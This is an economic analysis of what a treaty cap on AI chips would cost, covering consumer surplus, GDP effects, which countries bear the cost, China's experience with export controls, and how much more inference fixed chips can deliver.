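Spending is a poor guide to the value of chatbots, because most people use them for free. Another approach is to ask users how much they would have to be paid to give them up. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an early estimate by the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson that Americans got $97 billion of consumer surplus (the value users receive beyond what they pay) from generative AI in 2024, compared with US revenue of about $7 billion for the main developers.

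In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) describe two larger surveys, from July 2025 and March 2026. They asked users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a payment, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500, and used the share who refused each amount to work out a demand curve. The average user wanted $98 to give up the tools for a month in 2025 and $124.50 in 2026. Across 99 million users in 2025 and 115 million in 2026, that comes to $116 billion and $172 billion a year. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the figure at $183 billion in July 2026. The increase since March came from new users, because the average value per user fell slightly.

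These totals are what Americans would lose if every AI tool disappeared. A cap would remove only some of the use, and the survey suggests that the value is spread very unevenly across users. The median user in March 2026 would have given up a month's access for about $11, so the half of users who value it least, some 58 million people, account for at most $8 billion of the $172 billion. But 12% refused to give up a month's access even for $500. If the same share of all users would refuse, that group accounts for at least $83 billion, or nearly half of the total.

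On these figures, consumers would lose little if a shortage drove away only casual users. But casual users are likely to use little computing, so losing the most casual half of users wouldn't free half the chips. A cap that halved inference would also have to reduce use by some of the people who value it more.

Some flaws in the surveys could make the totals too high. The questions were hypothetical, people tend to demand more for giving something up than they would pay to get it, and some who refused $500 may have disliked the question. Other flaws make the totals too low. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count no value above $500, and many people forget the AI inside a search engine or a customer-service line. The surveys also omit most of what employers gain, because respondents reported the value to themselves, even though nearly half used AI at work.

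### Why revenue per chip overstates the loss

A common shortcut, multiplying the industry's revenue per chip by the number of chips a cap would remove, overstates the loss because it ignores what suppliers would save. On Korinek and McKelvey's figures, $110 billion of computing produced $164 billion of AI services in 2025. Removing 1% of that computing would reduce revenue by $1.6 billion, but suppliers would save $1.1 billion on computing and $0.1 billion on labor. The loss would be about $0.4 billion, even if the lost customers paid the average price.

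The customers who lose service under a cap would probably be those who pay less than average, because an owner who loses a few chips will drop the customers who bring in the least per hour of computing. Prices vary widely by use. In late 2025, developers working on search engine optimization paid $1.40 per million input tokens, while those doing translation paid 17 cents, according to Demirer and colleagues. Revenue per chip differs less than these prices do, since translation runs on smaller models that need less chip time. Average revenue becomes a better guide to the loss only when the cap is tight enough to affect ordinary customers.

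Revenue has other problems as a measure. The $164 billion was modeled by adding a 50% markup to the estimated cost of inference, and actual receipts were far smaller. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate of $14.2 billion for worldwide consumer revenue from generative AI in 2025. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate of $8.4 billion for businesses' spending on direct access to models by mid-2025. The gap is wide partly because Korinek and McKelvey also count the computing behind free services and, presumably, the chips that companies use on their own products, such as ranking posts and advertisements. A cap would restrict those chips as well, so their broader base suits this question better. It is also less certain, because much of that computing was never billed to anyone.

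Revenue has grown quickly since then. As more users pay, it should become a better guide to what they value, though still not to the value of the last chip.

### Investment is a cost as well as a source of growth

AI-related investment has made up a large part of recent American growth, and a binding cap would stop some of that investment. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026), an analysis from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, measured investment in categories related to AI, such as software, computers and data centers. According to Epoch AI's summary of the analysis, this investment contributed about 1 percentage point to real GDP growth in the first three quarters of 2025. That was almost 40% of total growth, and more than computer investment contributed at the height of the dot-com boom.

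The figure depends heavily on how one treats imports. GDP measures what a country produces, so when an American company buys a server made abroad, statisticians add the purchase to investment and subtract it again as an import. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found that AI spending gave US demand an outsized boost in those same three quarters but contributed less to GDP. Imports offset even more of the boost at the end of the year. In a Federal Reserve Board note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) combined software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then adjusted for trade. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports their finding that AI spending added 0.75 percentage points to annualized growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 and imports subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14. In the next quarter, the net contribution was 0.73 points out of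 total growth of 2.1%.

So canceling all of that spending in late 2025 would hardly have changed measured growth, although companies would have ended the year with far fewer chips. Canceling it in early 2026 would have removed about a third of measured growth, but the chips' usefulness can't have changed that much in three months.

The domestic part of the spending is not a gain in itself either. If a company pays electricians and builders $1 billion to put up a data center, GDP rises by $1 billion, but those people could have built apartments or power lines instead, and nobody is better off until the data center does something useful. The company builds because it expects to sell the computing, so adding the cost of the building to the value of the computing would count the same benefit twice.

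If a cap arrived suddenly, some electricians would spend months without work, and the economy would lose their output until they found other jobs. A cap announced years ahead would cause much less of this loss.

### The growth that might come later

The largest possible loss is the productivity gains that a cap prevents or delays. Experiments regularly show that people finish specific tasks faster with AI. In testimony to a US Senate committee, *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, Rinehart (2026) notes that trials and surveys now cover fields from customer support and software to legal analysis and education. But finishing a task faster doesn't guarantee more output. If programmers write code in half the time but wait just as long for review, the company releases little more software than before.

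Soto and colleagues looked for an effect in national statistics by sorting industries by their exposure to AI. Productivity grew faster in information, finance and professional services than in less exposed industries, but the growth trends in all three groups had been fairly steady, so the gains from individual tasks had not yet added up to a visible change. The St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* puts average growth in total factor productivity, which is output relative to labor and capital combined, at 1.11% a year since the launch of ChatGPT, compared with a historical average of 1.23%.

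This is evidence that a cap in the past few years would have reduced measured growth only slightly. It is much weaker evidence about the next ten years, because many firms that have adopted AI still use it lightly, and earlier general-purpose technologies took years to raise measured productivity. Total factor productivity also changes for many reasons, so a small contribution from AI might not be visible in the data.

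Korinek and McKelvey's estimates suggest how large the cost could become. They estimate that the quality-adjusted output of inference grew about 39-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, because computing expanded while the price of a given level of ability fell 94% a year. If those improvements had passed fully into final goods and services, real US GDP would have been about 4 percentage points higher in 2025. That is more than $1 trillion, over twenty times the largest loss in the table above.

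They present this as an upper bound, and it assumes that a model with much better benchmark scores is proportionally more useful to the economy. Current statistics give little support for that. A cap also couldn't take away all of the improvement. American AI computing roughly tripled each year, so better software and methods account for a factor of about twelve in the 39-fold improvement. A tight cap would slow the kind of research that produced some of those methods, but much of the progress could continue on a fixed stock of chips.

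The argument that a cap could cost much more in the future depends on AI replacing workers instead of assisting them. Earlier computers made people more productive, so the benefits of computing could grow only as fast as people found ways to use it. Korinek and McKelvey think AI could remove this limit if it becomes a close substitute for human labor. The value of computing would then depend on wages, and the price of AI services might stop falling.

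A rough calculation shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose each H100e could do work worth $30 for every hour it ran, and that computing cost $4.50 an hour, about what Google agreed to pay SpaceX. A cap that kept a million H100e out of use for a year would then cost $223 billion. Today's uses are worth far less on average, and the price of the work would fall if there were tens of millions of such chips. But a fraction of this value, across a growing stock, would still exceed every current estimate of what AI is worth to its users.

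Smaller effects also add up if they last. A cap that reduced growth by half a percentage point a year would leave output about 5% lower after ten years, or roughly $1.5 trillion a year at the present size of the US economy. Whether a cap would slow growth that much depends on how soon AI can do whole jobs more cheaply than people. Soto and colleagues point out that technical ability isn't enough for firms to adopt AI, because they also have to pay for integration and inference. A cap would directly raise the cost of inference, and would delay adoption most in jobs where AI was only slightly cheaper than a worker.

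## Which countries would bear the cost?

The United States has most of the world's AI chips. A customs-based estimate from October 2026 in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The other 18% is spread across countries with nearly four-fifths of the world's people, and many people there use chips in the United States without knowing it.

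Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) separately estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. That excludes smuggled chips, which would add about 3 percentage points on Epoch AI's central estimate. Smuggling therefore probably explains most of the gap between 5% and 10%. Some smuggling can be detected in customs data. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Neither the 5% nor the 10% figure includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

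American companies probably own an even larger share of the world's AI chips than the share located in the United States. Five of them own 71% of the world's AI computing power and SpaceXAI owns roughly another 3%, before counting CoreWeave and other American owners. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company, so by its count OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of the chips they use.

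### One chip, three countries

A country's companies and its territory can have very different roles in the AI supply chain. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) records the positions each country occupies through its companies and through activity on its territory. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions, but activity in Switzerland accounts for only one. Vietnam's companies are linked to one, while its territory hosts four, including a stage where contractors assemble and test chips.

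A chip in a Malaysian data center may belong to an American cloud company and be used to answer questions from users in India. Who bears the cost first depends on which of the three countries the treaty counts the chip against.

| The treaty counts chips by | This chip counts against | Who loses first if the ceiling is tight | How to avoid the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Malaysia | Malaysian builders, power companies and tax collectors | Build in another country |
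| Owner's headquarters | United States | The American cloud company | Sell the chip to a foreign firm |
| User's home country | India | Indian users | Rent through a foreign intermediary |

Suppose an American company wants to build a data center in Malaysia to serve customers in India, but Malaysia has reached its ceiling on chips located there. If Thailand still has room, the company builds there instead, its Indian customers notice little, and Malaysia loses the business. If every other country is also at its ceiling, the company can't build anywhere and its Indian customers pay more.

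Under an ownership cap, the American company could sell its chip to a Malaysian firm. The data center would stay open and the Indian users would keep their service, but the profit would go to the new owner. While some countries are below their caps, the counting rule therefore determines whether the host or the owner loses business. Once every country has reached its cap, such sales no longer help, and users everywhere bear the cost under either rule.

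### Scarcity moves money between countries

When buyers and chip owners live in the same country, most of what the buyers lose under a cap stays there as income for the owners. A country that rents its computing from abroad gets none of that income. In the example of ten buyers and five hours, if the buyers are all Indian and the owner is American, India loses $30 and the United States gains $20.

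By this narrow measure, the United States could even lose nothing from a worldwide cap. Suppose American companies own all the chips, the cap halves inference, and the elasticity of demand is 1. For every $100 that users would have spent without the cap, users lose $69 and owners gain $50. If foreigners account for 28% of the spending, they bear $19 of the users' loss. Americans bear the other $50, which the owners' gain offsets, so the United States breaks even. The break-even share is 25% with an elasticity of 0.5 and 29% with an elasticity of 2. If the foreign share is above the break-even level, the United States gains and other countries lose more than the world as a whole does.

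This leaves out markups, lost research and any growth AI might bring later. It also requires the cap to bind everywhere. If only the United States had a cap, owners elsewhere could buy more chips and collect the higher price.

The foreign share of AI use is poorly known. Customs officers record servers that cross a border but not computing rented across one, so statisticians must rely on company reports, which generally group AI with other computer services. If an American company sells computing through an Irish subsidiary, the sale may not appear as an American export.

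*Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that Chinese companies were renting about 1.2 million H100e abroad in November 2026. At an assumed price of $2 per H100e per hour, a year's rent would be about $21 billion. Three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold 94% of the computing capacity that Epoch AI tracks at foreign sites linked to Chinese tenants. The company that runs the two largest sites gets 69% of its revenue from a single customer, which ChinaTalk thinks is ByteDance, TikTok's parent company.

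American exporters have lost business over the same trade. In early November 2026, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after US officials expressed concerns. If each chip had rented for $2 an hour, the lease would have brought Oracle about $1.8 billion a year in revenue.

### The quotas of 2025

The AI Diffusion framework, the American export rule of January 2025, divided countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies had no national quota. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained cut off from advanced chips. Everyone else got a basic quota of about 50,000 H100-class chips through 2027. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would presume approval of license applications until a country reached its quota and deny them afterwards.

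Large cloud companies could avoid the quotas, because each authorized firm from a top-tier country could place up to 7% of its chips in each middle-tier country, separately from that country's quota. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, so its limit would have been 350,000 per country, or seven times the host's basic quota. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that firms from middle-tier countries could apply only for a "national" authorization, with a separate limit in each country.

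The framework would therefore have restricted Malaysian ownership of chips much more than Malaysian use of AI. That fits its stated purpose, since the White House considered it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails." A middle-tier government that wanted its own AI industry would have borne most of the cost, while its citizens could have kept using American services.

The quotas were small compared with what companies later built. Sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam, whose tenants are probably Chinese, added about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026, seven times the two countries' combined basic quotas for three years. Some of this building might have qualified for an authorization, and some would have gone elsewhere, but the basic quotas would have blocked most of it unless they were relaxed.

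Nvidia argued that the framework would weaken American competitiveness. The European Commission objected because it restricted sales to some EU members but not others. Harithas (2025), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the framework "sweeping" and "interventionist" because it governed how many chips buyers could import, where they could put them, and how they had to secure them.

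The Commerce Department announced on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, when it wrote that the rule "has never been enforced," according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

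There is no record of what the quotas cost anyone. The framework is also weak evidence of what countries would agree to, because Washington imposed it on its customers and did not cap computing inside the United States. A treaty cap would have to cover the United States, which holds 72% of the chips.

The rule that replaced it counts chips partly by who uses them. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), suppliers now need a license to ship advanced chips to a foreign data center that gives companies headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H100s. A chip in Johor can therefore count as Chinese if a Chinese company rents it. The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Malaysia and four other countries, but exempts shipments to buyers with an American parent company if the exporter files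 monthly reports on them. Two data centers in Johor with identical chips and customers can therefore face different rules if only one has an American parent company.

### How China got by with fewer chips

American controls have limited China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, so China is the best available example of a large economy that wants more AI computing than it can easily get. However, the Chinese government has also restricted some imports of American chips, which makes the effect of the American controls harder to isolate.

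Chinese companies first spent almost $18 billion on the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with the controls, before Washington restricted it in April 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), this bought only about 220,000 H100e, at some $80,000 each. Because an H20 performs about 15% as many operations as an H100, that came to roughly 1.5 million chips. Each reads its memory slightly faster than an H100 and is well suited to serving users, so China's 5% share of the world's H100e understates how much inference it can do.

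China has also made more of its own chips, which have partly replaced the lost imports. By early 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper. Yet Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

Renting foreign chips was easier for China than importing them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the controls clearly covered chip shipments, but BIS had advised that supplying computing capacity was a service outside its rules. ChinaTalk estimates that rented foreign chips made up about a fifth of China's computing in November 2026, and a third of what it could use to train the most advanced models. ChinaTalk's April estimate, which used a different method, put the overall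 share at more than a third. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected the share to be about 24% by the end of 2026, with three-quarters of the rented capacity in Southeast Asia.

Estimates of smuggling are even less certain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100 equivalents were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The low figure would mean that journalists and prosecutors have already found nearly all of the smuggled computing power, while the high figure would mean that smugglers supplied most of China's AI computing.

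Epoch AI reached the median by combining two estimates. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that smugglers diverted almost 300,000 H100e. Epoch AI discounts this total for false or exaggerated claims, then scales it up to 530,000 H100e by assuming that about a quarter of all diversion has been publicly reported. That share is a guess, and the range used in the model is 10% to 80%. The second estimate multiplies the number of chip dealers in China by the volume each one handles, which gives 700,000 H100e.

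The two results are reasonably close, but the methods use some of the same news reports. Epoch AI also averaged the simulated results, which made the combined range narrower than either method's range. If both methods share an error, the true uncertainty is wider than the published interval.

The smuggling cases also suggest how much extra buyers will pay when chips are scarce. One dealer's chips reportedly sold for $103 million, about 106% above the manufacturer's price of roughly $50 million. Another's reportedly sold for $230 million, 28% above the manufacturer's price of $180 million. In a legal market with a cap, most of such a premium would be a transfer from buyers to chip owners, but some of the smuggling premium covered shell companies, detours and the risk of prison, which are real losses to the economy.

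Finally, Chinese developers have built models that need less computing and have trained some of them on the answers of stronger models, which is called distillation. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing for training as China, but that the best Chinese models are only about 6.5 months behind, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (in Russian). Part of that success depends on American developers continuing to devote computing to models that others can learn from, so a treaty that capped every country would leave Chinese developers with less to copy.

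### What Chinese users went without

The effect of chip scarcity on ordinary commercial use in China is much harder to measure than the number of chips. Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. Scarcity may explain some of that gap, but so may lower prices, free models and customers with less money to spend. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) asserts that limited computing forces Chinese companies to choose between improving their models now and preparing for further sanctions. It also describes AI adoption as growing quickly across Chinese industry. Both claims are plausible, but neither is an estimate of how much service anyone lost.

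The most direct attempt to measure Chinese demand does not settle which countries would bear the cost. ChinaTalk's supply-side study, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, counted about 2.8 million H100e in April 2026, including rented and smuggled chips. Its companion, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, estimated that all of China's chatbots, business services, recommendations and other inference needed 237,000 H100e running nonstop. Because chips in service aren't always busy, it raised this to an installed base of 431,000, then added 128,000 for training. It divided the sum by 20%, the assumed share of the country's whole fleet that is operating at a given moment, and also got 2.8 million.

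That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the result depends on the assumed share. It would be 5.6 million with a share of 10% and 1.9 million with a share of 30%, and the analysis treats both shares as plausible. The figure for business use, the largest category of inference, is also a guess, set at 40% of the American level.

If the 20% figure is roughly right, though, most of China's chips are idle or unavailable while Chinese companies pay double for smuggled ones. This could happen if the companies that hold the chips aren't the ones that need them, and RAND criticizes how Chinese policy allocates chips among companies. Under a national ceiling, too, a country might have enough chips in total to serve its users but leave many of them without service because a government or a few large companies held on to the spare capacity.

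A worldwide cap would probably be harder to live with than China's experience suggests. If a fifth of China's computing is rented and a third of the rest is smuggled, the two sources supply nearly half of it (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.47), though the estimates come from different dates. An effective cap would block the smuggling and leave far less spare capacity abroad to rent. Huawei's chips would also count toward China's cap. Chinese companies would then have to rely mainly on getting more work out of each chip.

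## How much more inference can a fixed stock of chips deliver?

A country that has reached its chip cap can still serve more users by getting more answers out of each chip. The possible gain depends on what limits the chip's output, which changes partway through every request.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Suppose a user pastes a cookbook chapter into the cooking chatbot and asks for a week of menus. The model's parameters, its internal numbers, are stored in the chips' memory, and a chip has to fetch them before calculating with them.

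In the first stage, called prefill, the chips read the whole chapter at once. They fetch each parameter and apply it to many tokens, so calculation takes longer than fetching and limits the speed of this stage. They also store intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache (KV cache), so they don't have to process the chapter again.

In the second stage, called decode, the chips write the menus one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, they must fetch the parameters and the stored results from memory again. They do only a little arithmetic with each value, so memory bandwidth limits how fast they can write.

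### One model on one rack

Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate of the world's inference capacity analyzes these two stages for Kimi K2.6, Moonshot's large open-weight model, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. In the basic case, each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000.

The model's trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. The rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes per second, so reading all the parameters once takes about 0.87 milliseconds, and reading them the thousand times needed for a full answer takes 868 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one user takes about 1.5 milliseconds across both stages. A rack that served one person at a time would therefore leave its arithmetic circuits idle almost all the time.

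Operators avoid this by batching, which means serving many users together. One pass through the parameters then produces a token for every user in the batch. Each user still adds 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic and 0.5 milliseconds of memory traffic, mostly for their own KV cache. The rack can also read one batch's prompts while it writes another batch's answers, so the slower of the two resources determines the total time. With B users:

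time per batch, in milliseconds = the larger of 1.5 × B (arithmetic) and 869 + 0.5 × B (memory)

| Users in the batch | Arithmetic (ms) | Memory (ms) | Output tokens per second, whole rack | Output tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 919 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 400 | 600 | 1,069 | 374,000 | 935 |
| 869 | 1,304 | 1,304 | 667,000 | 767 |
| 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,869 | 667,000 | 333 |

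Increasing the batch from 100 users to 869 raises the rack's output about sixfold. Beyond that, the chips' arithmetic speed limits output, and a larger batch only makes everyone wait longer.

Real racks do worse than this. Epoch AI's fuller version of the model gives 610,000 to 640,000 tokens per second. Epoch AI compared its predictions with 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same design, and found that the chips achieved about 65% of their advertised arithmetic speed and 30% of their advertised bandwidth, with a delay of about 5 milliseconds at each step. Adjusting for these results lowers the estimate to 400,000 tokens per second per rack. This adjustment is an extrapolation, because the fastest of those runs used much smaller systems than a full rack.

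Multiplying this by the 48,000 racks of GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 gives the 20 billion output tokens per second for short requests. When the input is 16 times longer, at 128,000 tokens, output falls 40-fold, to 500 million tokens per second. Output falls by more than the input grows because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length.

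The 500 million figure is probably too pessimistic for coding agents. Epoch AI treated every request as new, but an agent mostly resends the same long history with a little added at the end. Operators don't have to process that history again if they have kept the KV cache.

### Seven ways to get more from the same chips

Utilization is the share of time a chip spends on useful work. People tend to use AI during the same waking hours, so a stock of chips large enough for the busiest hour is partly idle at night. ChinaTalk's demand-side study assumed that chips serving users in China were busy about 55% of the time. If operators raised that to 80% by moving work that can wait into quiet hours, the same chips would do 45% more. Operators can also increase output by keeping both parts of the chip busy at once. In the example above, a rack with 869 users takes 1,304 milliseconds per batch when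 it overlaps reading and writing. It would take 2,173 milliseconds if it finished all its reading before it started writing, so overlapping the two raises output by two-thirds.

A chip can be busy without doing useful work, though. If it runs out of memory, it may discard one user's KV cache to make room for another's, then rebuild it when the first user returns. WEKA's *NAND Research introduces scorecard measuring graphics processor inference work* (2026) warns that operators who only look at utilization will miss this waste. WEKA has a commercial interest here because it sells storage that reduces the problem, but chips do lose work this way.

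Batching could in principle give the sixfold gain in the table, but any serious provider already does it. Most of the remaining gain is in small deployments, such as a hospital that runs its own model for a few dozen doctors. A country short of chips could move such users onto shared servers, though they would lose some privacy and local control.

Lower-precision numbers take up less memory, so the chip has less data to fetch. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, by the venture capital firm Wing, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which needs about 1,053 gigabytes with 16-bit numbers, while a server with eight H100s holds 640. With 8-bit numbers, the model needs roughly half as much memory and fits on one server instead of two. Peak arithmetic speed also roughly doubles each time the number of bits halves, if the chip has circuits for the smaller format, but the H100 has none for 4-bit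 arithmetic. Few halvings are left, because Kimi K2.6 already stores its parameters in 4 bits and models lose accuracy when the numbers get too coarse. New formats also take time to spread, and earlier ones took three to four years, according to Epoch AI.

Reusing cached prompts matters most for agents. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, replayed 393 coding sessions from staff at their firm, SemiAnalysis, on different chips. In their runs of the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and only 413 output tokens. In a test of another model, MiniMax M3, the cache could have covered 96% of the input. One arrangement of the chips, which gave each group a private part of the cache, reused only 29% because sessions kept landing on the wrong group. With slightly more users, the same arrangement delivered 40% less than a simpler one. For the median DeepSeek request,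 96% reuse would leave the chips about 3,500 new tokens to read, while 29% reuse would leave more than 62,000.

Caching also lets a country add inference capacity without adding accelerators. Servers can keep part of the KV cache in ordinary computer memory, which no proposed cap counts. With 196 sessions running at once on Nvidia's B200, Quilici and colleagues found that the cache in the chips' own memory covered 73% of the input, and the cache in ordinary memory covered almost another 20%. But relying on ordinary memory with many users made the older H200 unreasonably slow.

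Speculative decoding uses a small, fast model to guess the next several tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. If the guesses are right, the large model produces several tokens with the memory traffic it would normally need for one. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decode speed at a given batch size but raises total output by a factor of only 1.6 to 2, because it does not speed up prefill.

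Distilling a large model into a small one reduces the arithmetic needed for each token. Keeping the quality is hard, and the evidence on how well distillation does this comes mostly from prices, which other factors also affect.

Finally, operators can send easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large model. Suppose 60% of requests are easy and the small model needs a tenth as much computing as the large one. If easy and hard requests are equally long, total computing falls to 46% of its previous level, and the same chips can serve 2.2 times as many requests. But easy requests tend to be short. If they used only 20% of the computing before routing, the same chips can serve only 1.2 times as many requests. Routing will save a smaller share of computing as long agent sessions take up more of the total.

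### Which gains multiply?

Multiplying the best figures for these methods greatly overstates their combined gain, because methods that relieve the same bottleneck overlap. Epoch AI's simplified formula shows this for batching and speculative decoding, assuming speculation cuts memory time to a third and adds no arithmetic. For a rack with 100 users, speculation alone triples output, and increasing the batch to 869 users alone raises it sixfold. Doing both also raises it sixfold, because arithmetic becomes the limit. Speculation still helps because it lets the rack reach full output with about 220 users rather than 869, and each user gets a faster answer.

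Combining methods that relieve different bottlenecks can yield more than the sum of their separate gains. For example, suppose caching removes 95% of the prefill arithmetic on the same rack with 869 users.

| 869 users per rack | Arithmetic (ms) | Memory (ms) | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 1,304 | 1,304 | 667,000 |
| Cached prompts | 478 | 1,304 | 667,000 |
| Speculative decoding | 1,304 | 434 | 667,000 |
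| Both | 478 | 434 | 1,820,000 |

In this example, neither method adds anything alone, but together they add 170%. The example is artificial because it assumes that the rack starts with arithmetic and memory bandwidth perfectly balanced. Real chips achieve a smaller share of their advertised bandwidth than of their advertised arithmetic, so memory is usually the tighter limit and speculation alone helps.

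Smaller models and routing reduce the computation needed to serve requests, so their gains mostly multiply with those from other methods. But they overlap with each other, because routing saves little more once every request goes to a small model.

### Unchanged hardware in 2026

The cleanest evidence comes from tests run on the same chips before and after a software change. TechBriefly's *Nvidia reports 50x throughput gain for Blackwell Ultra in agentic AI push* (2026) reports that output per chip in SemiAnalysis' benchmarks doubled at some response speeds between October 2025 and February 2026, as Nvidia improved its inference software. The gain may be smaller at other speeds, since Nvidia published the claim and had an incentive to choose the speeds that showed the most improvement.

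Training software has also improved. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* (in German) reports that in the latest round of an industry benchmark, AMD's results rose about 20% on the same hardware and Nvidia's rose 20% to 85%, depending on the task. The article attributes part of this to coding agents, which can now tune the low-level programs that run on the chips.

Some of these gains come only from fixing software that ran a model poorly at first. When Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, Nvidia's B200 performed very poorly on it because the standard open-source software couldn't combine speculative decoding with the way the model had to be split across chips. On AMD's MI355X, the same software was unusable for long sessions in the first week, according to Quilici and colleagues. An operator who fixes such problems can report a large improvement that a well-tuned fleet could not match.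 OpenAI and Anthropic employ specialists to tune their systems, so they presumably have less to gain than a company that uses free software without tuning it.

It seems reasonable to expect an ordinary operator to get 1.5 to 2 times as much inference from the same chips in the first year of a binding cap, through software alone and without changing models. This is a judgment based on a few tests, and nobody has measured the gain across a national fleet. Scarcity would increase the gain, because engineers work harder on efficiency when they can't buy more chips.

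### Why prices fall faster than computing needs

Falling prices suggest much larger gains. Epoch AI finds that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. A capped country could not count on all of that, because a price has three parts:

price per token = price of a chip-hour × markup ÷ tokens per chip-hour

A lower price lets a fixed stock of chips serve more people only to the extent that it reflects less computing per token. Moonshot charges $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, while OpenAI charges $30 for GPT-5.5, or 7.5 times as much. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of its price as gross margin, while Moonshot sells nearly at cost. If so, GPT-5.5 costs about $15 per million output tokens to serve, and switching to Kimi reduces computing by a factor of 3.75, half what the prices suggest.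 Kimi is also less capable. It scores 152 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, 8 points below GPT-5.5 and close to where GPT-5 stood in August 2025.

Cheaper chips can also lower the price of inference. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026) report in *The Iron(wood) Throne* that Google's TPUv7 gave up to 50% better performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300 on one model. A company that switches saves money, but any part of the advantage that comes from a lower price per chip doesn't let it run more inference under a cap.

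The largest claimed gains come from comparing new chips with old ones. NVIDIA advertises up to 30 times more output per megawatt from its Vera Rubin racks than from GB300 racks. That comparison is at 160 tokens per second for each user, which is faster than most people read, and such ratios can become very large at speeds the older system barely reaches. Epoch AI estimates that the same upgrade multiplies output per chip by about 2.2 under a standard workload.

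After removing the effects of margins and new chips, Korinek and McKelvey's figures, which rest on benchmark scores, leave a factor of about twelve a year for better software and models together. Most of that must come from the models, since serving software improves much more slowly. A capped country could therefore provide today's quality of service with far fewer chips after a few years, if someone kept developing better small models. It would find it much harder to give everyone the best model available.

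### How the unit of the cap changes the answer

A treaty cap still lets owners replace worn-out chips, and the replacements will be better at inference. How much better depends on what counts toward the cap.

The H200 has the same processor as the H100, so it counts as one H100e, but its memory is larger and faster. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 141 gigabytes at 4.8 terabytes per second for the H200, compared with 80 gigabytes at 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100. According to Wing, the H200 delivers up to 1.9 times as much output on one Llama model. A country that replaced all its H100s with H200s could nearly double its output on similar workloads without increasing its H100e count.

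Epoch AI now measures this difference for the whole stock with the Inference Performance Index, which Li (2026) introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li used the index to calculate the 4.6-fold growth in agentic inference. 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, so inference per H100e rose about 1.8-fold in a year.

The index, as described in an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), estimates how many agent requests a chip can handle at once when each has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones. By mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied 73% of the world's capacity for this work but only 50% of its 8-bit computing power. Per H100e, Blackwell chips therefore do about 2.7 times as much agentic inference as other chips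 do on average.

On the same index, one GB300 does the work of eight H200s. If it counts as about 2.5 H100e, like the GB200, the choice of unit has a large effect on a country that starts with only H200s and replaces them with GB300s:

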